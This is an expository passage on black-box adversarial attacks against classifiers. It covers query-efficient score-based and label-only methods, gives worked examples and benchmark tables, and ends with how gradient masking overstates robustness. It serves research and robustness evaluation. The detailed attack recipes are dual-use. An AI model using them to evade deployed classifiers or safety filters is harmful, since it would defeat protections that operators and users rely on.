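If the model returns a probability for each class, the Carlini-Wagner objective survives almost unchanged. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, replace each logit in the hinge with the logarithm of the class's probability:

max(maxᵢ≠ₜ log pᵢ − log pₜ, −κ).

They present this as a new, "hinge-like" loss, but for a softmax classifier it equals the original one. The logarithm of pᵢ is Zᵢ minus a term that is the same for every class, so that term cancels in the difference. The attacker can therefore compute the exact target deficit from the probabilities.

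To estimate the slope for pixel i, the attack moves that pixel up and down by a small h and compares the two values of the objective f:

(f(x' + h·eᵢ) − f(x' − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 for pixel i and 0 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues use h = 0.0001. This takes two queries per pixel value, so one full gradient for the Inception v3 network, with 268,203 pixel values, takes 536,406 queries. At ten milliseconds each, that is about an hour and a half for a single descent step.

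The ZOO attack updates only 128 randomly chosen pixel values at a time, with a separate Adam step for each. To shrink the search on large images, it optimises a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, enlarges it to the size of the image, and moves to 64 × 64 when progress stalls. In one targeted attack on a photograph of a bagel, the coarse search failed, but the attack used the pixels it had changed most to decide where to concentrate the finer search. Chen and colleagues report results comparable to those of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, but with much longer running times.

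The method depends on precise scores. In the one-dimensional example with two classes, the target has a probability of 0.0759 at the original input, and this probability differs by only 0.00007 between the two test points. A service that rounds to three decimals would return 0.076 both times, so the estimated slope would be zero. A larger h would fix this. With h = 0.05, the rounded probabilities are 0.060 and 0.095, which give a slope of −4.97 for the deficit, close to the true −5.

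### When the model returns only a label

In the hard-label setting the attacker cannot compute the hinge. If the attacker treats the label as a score, with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, the target deficit is 1 when the attack fails and −1 when it succeeds. The hinge with κ = 0 is then 1 or 0, which makes it the failure indicator. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) plot this for a small network in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, where the smooth surface of the Carlini-Wagner loss turns into flat steps. Finite differences are then zero at nearly every input, because both queries return the same label.

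Cheng and colleagues get around this by changing the question. Instead of asking whether a given input succeeds, they ask how far the attacker must go in a given direction θ before the label becomes t:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which C(x + λθ/‖θ‖) = t.

The attacker minimises g over directions. The two-pixel example from the last section, with a target deficit of 1 − 4δ₁ − δ₂, shows how g behaves if we ignore the box:

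| Angle from the first pixel's axis | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.250 |
| 14° | 0.243 |
| 45° | 0.283 |
| 90° | 1.000 |
| 105° | never reaches class t |

The minimum, at 14°, is the closest successful attack. This formulation needs no penalty weight, because every direction with a finite distance leads to a success.

To measure g, the attacker steps along the ray until the label becomes t and then bisects the last step. Narrowing the interval from 0.1 to 0.0001 takes ten queries. The attacker takes coarse steps first because a ray may enter and leave the target region several times, and bisecting the whole ray could find a distant crossing instead of the nearest one.

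The indicator's jump now supplies the measurement. Where a ray crosses a smooth boundary at an angle, turning the ray slightly moves the crossing slightly, so g has a slope. That slope depends on ∇u, the gradient of the target deficit at the crossing. For a unit vector θ and a small turn dθ, the distance changes by

dg = −g · (∇u · dθ) / (∇u · θ).

The attacker thus picks up information about the model's gradient through labels alone.

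Cheng and colleagues describe g as only "usually continuous". It can jump where a ray just grazes a bulge in the target region, because a slight turn makes the ray miss the bulge and travel on to a much more distant crossing, or to none. Hogan and Kailkhura claim continuity only "almost everywhere". They extend the idea to a single perturbation for many images, where the distance is the smallest that changes the labels of a chosen share of them. Requiring every image's label to change made the function hard to minimise, so they also tried combining the images' separate distances into one norm.

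### What the reformulation costs in queries

The 2018 attack, known as OPT, estimates the slope of g by measuring it in slightly different random directions, 20 per step. Its inventors tested it on 100 images per dataset, with the next class in the list as the target. They compared it with the Boundary Attack, a random walk published in 2017. The rows give different stopping points:

| | MNIST: queries | MNIST: mean L2 | CIFAR-10: queries | CIFAR-10: mean L2 |
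|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 58,508 | 2.01 | 140,572 | 0.221 |
| Boundary Attack, longer | 192,018 | 1.87 | 316,791 | 0.212 |
| OPT | 57,741 | 1.77 | 141,437 | 0.237 |
| OPT, longer | 73,293 | 1.71 | 186,753 | 0.230 |
| Carlini-Wagner, white-box | – | 1.42 | – | 0.190 |

On MNIST, OPT found closer examples with fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, the random walk did slightly better. This is stated in the paper's text, but the abstract says that OPT outperforms the random walk on all datasets. The best label-only result was 21% further from the original than the white-box result on MNIST and 12% further on CIFAR-10.

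OPT also works on gradient-boosted decision trees, which are not differentiable. In untargeted attacks on one such model trained on MNIST, it reached a mean distance of 0.61 with about 5,000 queries and 0.55 with about 32,000.

OPT uses most of its queries for bisection. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) noticed in *SIGN-OPT* that one query is enough to learn whether a new direction is better. Suppose the current direction reaches class t at distance g. The attacker tests the point at the same distance in the new direction. If the model labels that point t, the boundary in the new direction is no further away; otherwise, it is normally further. In the two-pixel example, the current direction of 45° has g = 0.283. At that distance, a direction of 40° succeeds and one of 50° fails, so the attacker turns towards the first pixel.

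Sign-OPT tests 200 random directions this way, adds up those that succeed, subtracts those that fail, and moves θ in the resulting direction. It bisects only once per step, to update g. In targeted attacks on MNIST, Sign-OPT reached the white-box attack's mean distance of 1.51 after about 12,000 queries, while the other label-only attacks needed more than 120,000.

The untargeted results on ImageNet show a similar gap. With 30,000 queries, the mean distance was 2.99 for Sign-OPT, 16.77 for OPT and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack. With 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT reached 1.21, below the 1.51 of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack in the same table. A white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well, so the Carlini-Wagner attack was probably not run at full strength. Its mean distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.25 in this comparison but 0.10 in the 2018 paper, which used the same network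 design.

### Averaging the indicator over random noise

Another way to get a slope from yes-or-no answers is to add random noise to the input and ask how often the attack succeeds. Let z be a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ the size of the noise. The success probability at x' is

S(x') = ∫ 1[C(y) = t] · p(y − x') dy,

where p is the density of the noise σz. The indicator inside the integral depends on y but not on x', which appears only in the smooth density. Differentiating with respect to x' therefore leaves the indicator alone and multiplies the density by (y − x')/σ². Writing y as x' + σz gives

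∇S(x') = (1/σ) · average of z · 1[C(x' + σz) = t].

The attacker draws many noise vectors, queries the model on each noisy input, adds up the vectors for which the attack succeeded, and divides by σ and by the total number drawn. The result estimates the true gradient of S, including the effect of the jump, which automatic differentiation leaves out because it treats the indicator as a constant.

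In the one-dimensional example, the noisy input succeeds when δ + σz is at least 0.5. With σ = 0.1:

| δ | Success probability | Slope | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000003 | 0.000015 | 3.5 million |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.54 | 44 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 2 |

Averaging makes the slope nonzero everywhere, but the slope at the original input is far too small to be useful. An attacker who starts there would see only failures for millions of queries, so the average would be zero. At the boundary, half of the queries succeed and the slope is about 270,000 times larger than at the original input.

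Wider noise would help in one dimension, where about one query in six succeeds from the original input with σ = 0.5. But noise of this size on each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a total length of almost 28, while its typical component in any one direction is only 0.5. As the noise widens, it destroys the picture long before it reliably moves the image towards class t.

HopSkipJump and similar attacks start from an input that already has the label t, such as another photograph of that class. HopSkipJump bisects the line between this input and the original to find a point on the boundary. It then samples noise around that point to estimate the direction of the target region, steps in that direction and bisects again. Cheng and colleagues found that HopSkipJump used about as many queries as Sign-OPT. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but in some cases Sign-OPT ended closer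 to the original.

Averaging also shifts the solution. In the example, an attacker who minimises δ² + 1 − S(δ) gets a δ of about 0.65, because a point exactly on the boundary fails half the time. HopSkipJump avoids this by using the estimate only to choose a direction and finding the boundary with the unsmoothed test.

### Accepting only steps that succeed

The Boundary Attack searches with random steps instead of estimating a slope. It starts from an input that the model already labels t, proposes a step near the boundary that brings the input closer to the original, and keeps the step only if the label is still t. Because it rejects every failure, however close to the original, it in effect minimises the distance plus the indicator from convex analysis, which is zero for successes and infinite for failures. Its weakness is that most random steps in a high-dimensional space make little progress.

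Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, bound how many random directions an attacker must draw to find one with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the true gradient. Each direction changes every pixel value by the same amount, either up or down. For CIFAR-10 images, the bound guarantees an even chance of finding one after about 15 trillion draws. The bound is loose. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, a normal approximation gives about 47 million draws, which is still far too many to be practical.

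RayS, an attack for the L-infinity distance, makes the search manageable by flipping the signs of large blocks of pixels, then progressively smaller ones. It keeps a flip only if the boundary is closer in the new direction. Liu and colleagues' DPAttack instead derives its starting direction from the frequency content of the original image, without using any queries, and then flips groups of neighbouring pixels that already share a sign.

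They tested untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs, with changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value. The success rates against a ResNet-50 network were:

| | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15% | 20.5% | 21% |
| RayS | 25% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA, a faster variant of RayS | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 66% | 97.5% | 100% |

HopSkipJump's success rate hardly rises after the first few hundred queries, which suggests a problem with its setup in this test. Even without HopSkipJump, the table shows that untargeted attacks now need far fewer queries than before. In 2019, they used tens of thousands per image, though those counts were for the L2 distance.

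Networks trained on adversarial examples are harder to attack. Against one such ImageNet network, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries, slightly more than ADBA's 45%.

### Why a chosen class is still expensive

An untargeted attack is easy to start because almost any large change to the input produces some wrong label. In a targeted attack, most directions may never reach the target region, and for those directions g is infinite and gives no information about how to adjust the direction.

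Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how often RayS-style directions lead to the target class. They took the direction from the original image to another image, kept only the sign of each pixel's change, and scanned along the resulting ray. When the other image came from an unrelated class, the ray reached the target class 21% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 0.5% of the time on ImageNet. When it came from the target class, the rates rose to 39% and 10%. Even then, the ray usually missed the target class because discarding the sizes of the changes means that it no longer passes through the other image.

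GuidedRay rotates, crops or otherwise alters a target-class image to produce many different directions, tests a single point on each, and keeps the first direction that succeeds. It then refines this direction as RayS does. The success rates in targeted attacks were:

| | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
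| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

Each pixel could change by at most 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for ImageNet. Although the ImageNet limit is four times the one in the untargeted test above, the best attack failed on most images after 5,000 queries. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4% when it had 30 examples of the target class instead of one.

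On two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images and the other attacks on at most 1.3%. These low rates do not establish that the networks are robust, because the attacks are weak.

### Attackers trained by policy gradient

The noise average belongs to a more general method from reinforcement learning. An attacker network with parameters θ defines a probability A(x' | x) for each possible altered input x', and a reward r(x') scores the result. The gradient of the average reward is

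average of r(x') · ∇ log A(x' | x),

where the gradient is taken with respect to θ. Only the attacker's own probabilities need a derivative, so the reward could be the success indicator itself. If A is Gaussian noise centred on a movable point, ∇ log A equals z/σ and the formula becomes the one for ∇S.

An indicator reward has the same weakness as the noise average does far from the boundary. If an untrained attacker succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the other 9,999 contribute nothing to the update. The attacker learns more from a reward that gives partial credit.

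Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, use partial credit and leave the indicator out of the reward. Their attacker replaces words or characters in a text so that a language classifier mislabels it. The task is natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reward is

α · (drop in the probability of the true label) + (1 − α) · (similarity of the two texts).

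The attack is untargeted, and α sets the same trade-off as the penalty weight in an image attack. A label change matters only after training, when it ends the search and counts as a success. The attack needs the classifier's probabilities, so it does not work in the hard-label setting. It reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about 2% or lower within 20 queries per text, not counting training queries.

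Apart from the similarity term, the reward depends only on the true label's probability, so a failed attack can receive a higher reward than a successful one. Maximising cross-entropy has the same problem. Two other versions of the reward, one of which weights the drop in the true label's probability by its original value, were not consistently better.

### Classifiers whose gradients mislead the attacker

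Policy gradients can also train the classifier. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers that pick a class at random according to their own probabilities and get a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Half of the time, training replaced this choice with a uniformly random class. They then attacked these networks and ordinary ones trained with cross-entropy. All the attacks were untargeted. The accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 was:

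| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Examples built on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |

The large gain in robustness measured with projected gradient descent almost vanishes under the other attacks. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead changes random squares of the image, keeping the changes that help. The clearest evidence comes from the examples built on the ordinary network, which fool the second network on all but 8.3% of images. The second network's true accuracy within the perturbation budget is therefore at most 8.3%, at least 47 percentage points below the projected gradient descent estimate.

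The budget allowed an L2 distance of 7, about 40 times the mean distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target class. An attack that fails on more than half of the images with a budget that large is probably searching badly, so the result should have raised suspicion.

Zou and colleagues trace the failure to small and unstable gradients. During the attack, the gradient's length was about 0.1 for the network trained by reinforcement learning and 0.6 for the ordinary one. The cosine similarity between successive gradients was about −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning network and 0.8 for the ordinary one. Two steps of length 0.3 move the image 0.57 if their cosine similarity is 0.8, but only 0.38 if it is −0.2. Over 250 steps, much of the movement can cancel out.

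The gradient's unstable direction probably matters more than its small size, because this version of projected gradient descent divides each gradient by its length, so a small gradient moves the image as far as a large one. The average gradient before the attack was also only about 10% shorter than in the ordinary network.

An evaluator can catch this problem with the transfer test that Carlini and Wagner recommended, or with an attack that uses no gradients.

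Reinforcement learning kept some of its benefit under these checks when Zou and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. Under Square Attack, the combination kept an accuracy of 32.4%, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. But projected gradient descent overstated this network's robustness too. It left the accuracy at 48.6%, while adversarial examples built on the network with adversarial training alone cut it to 22.6%.
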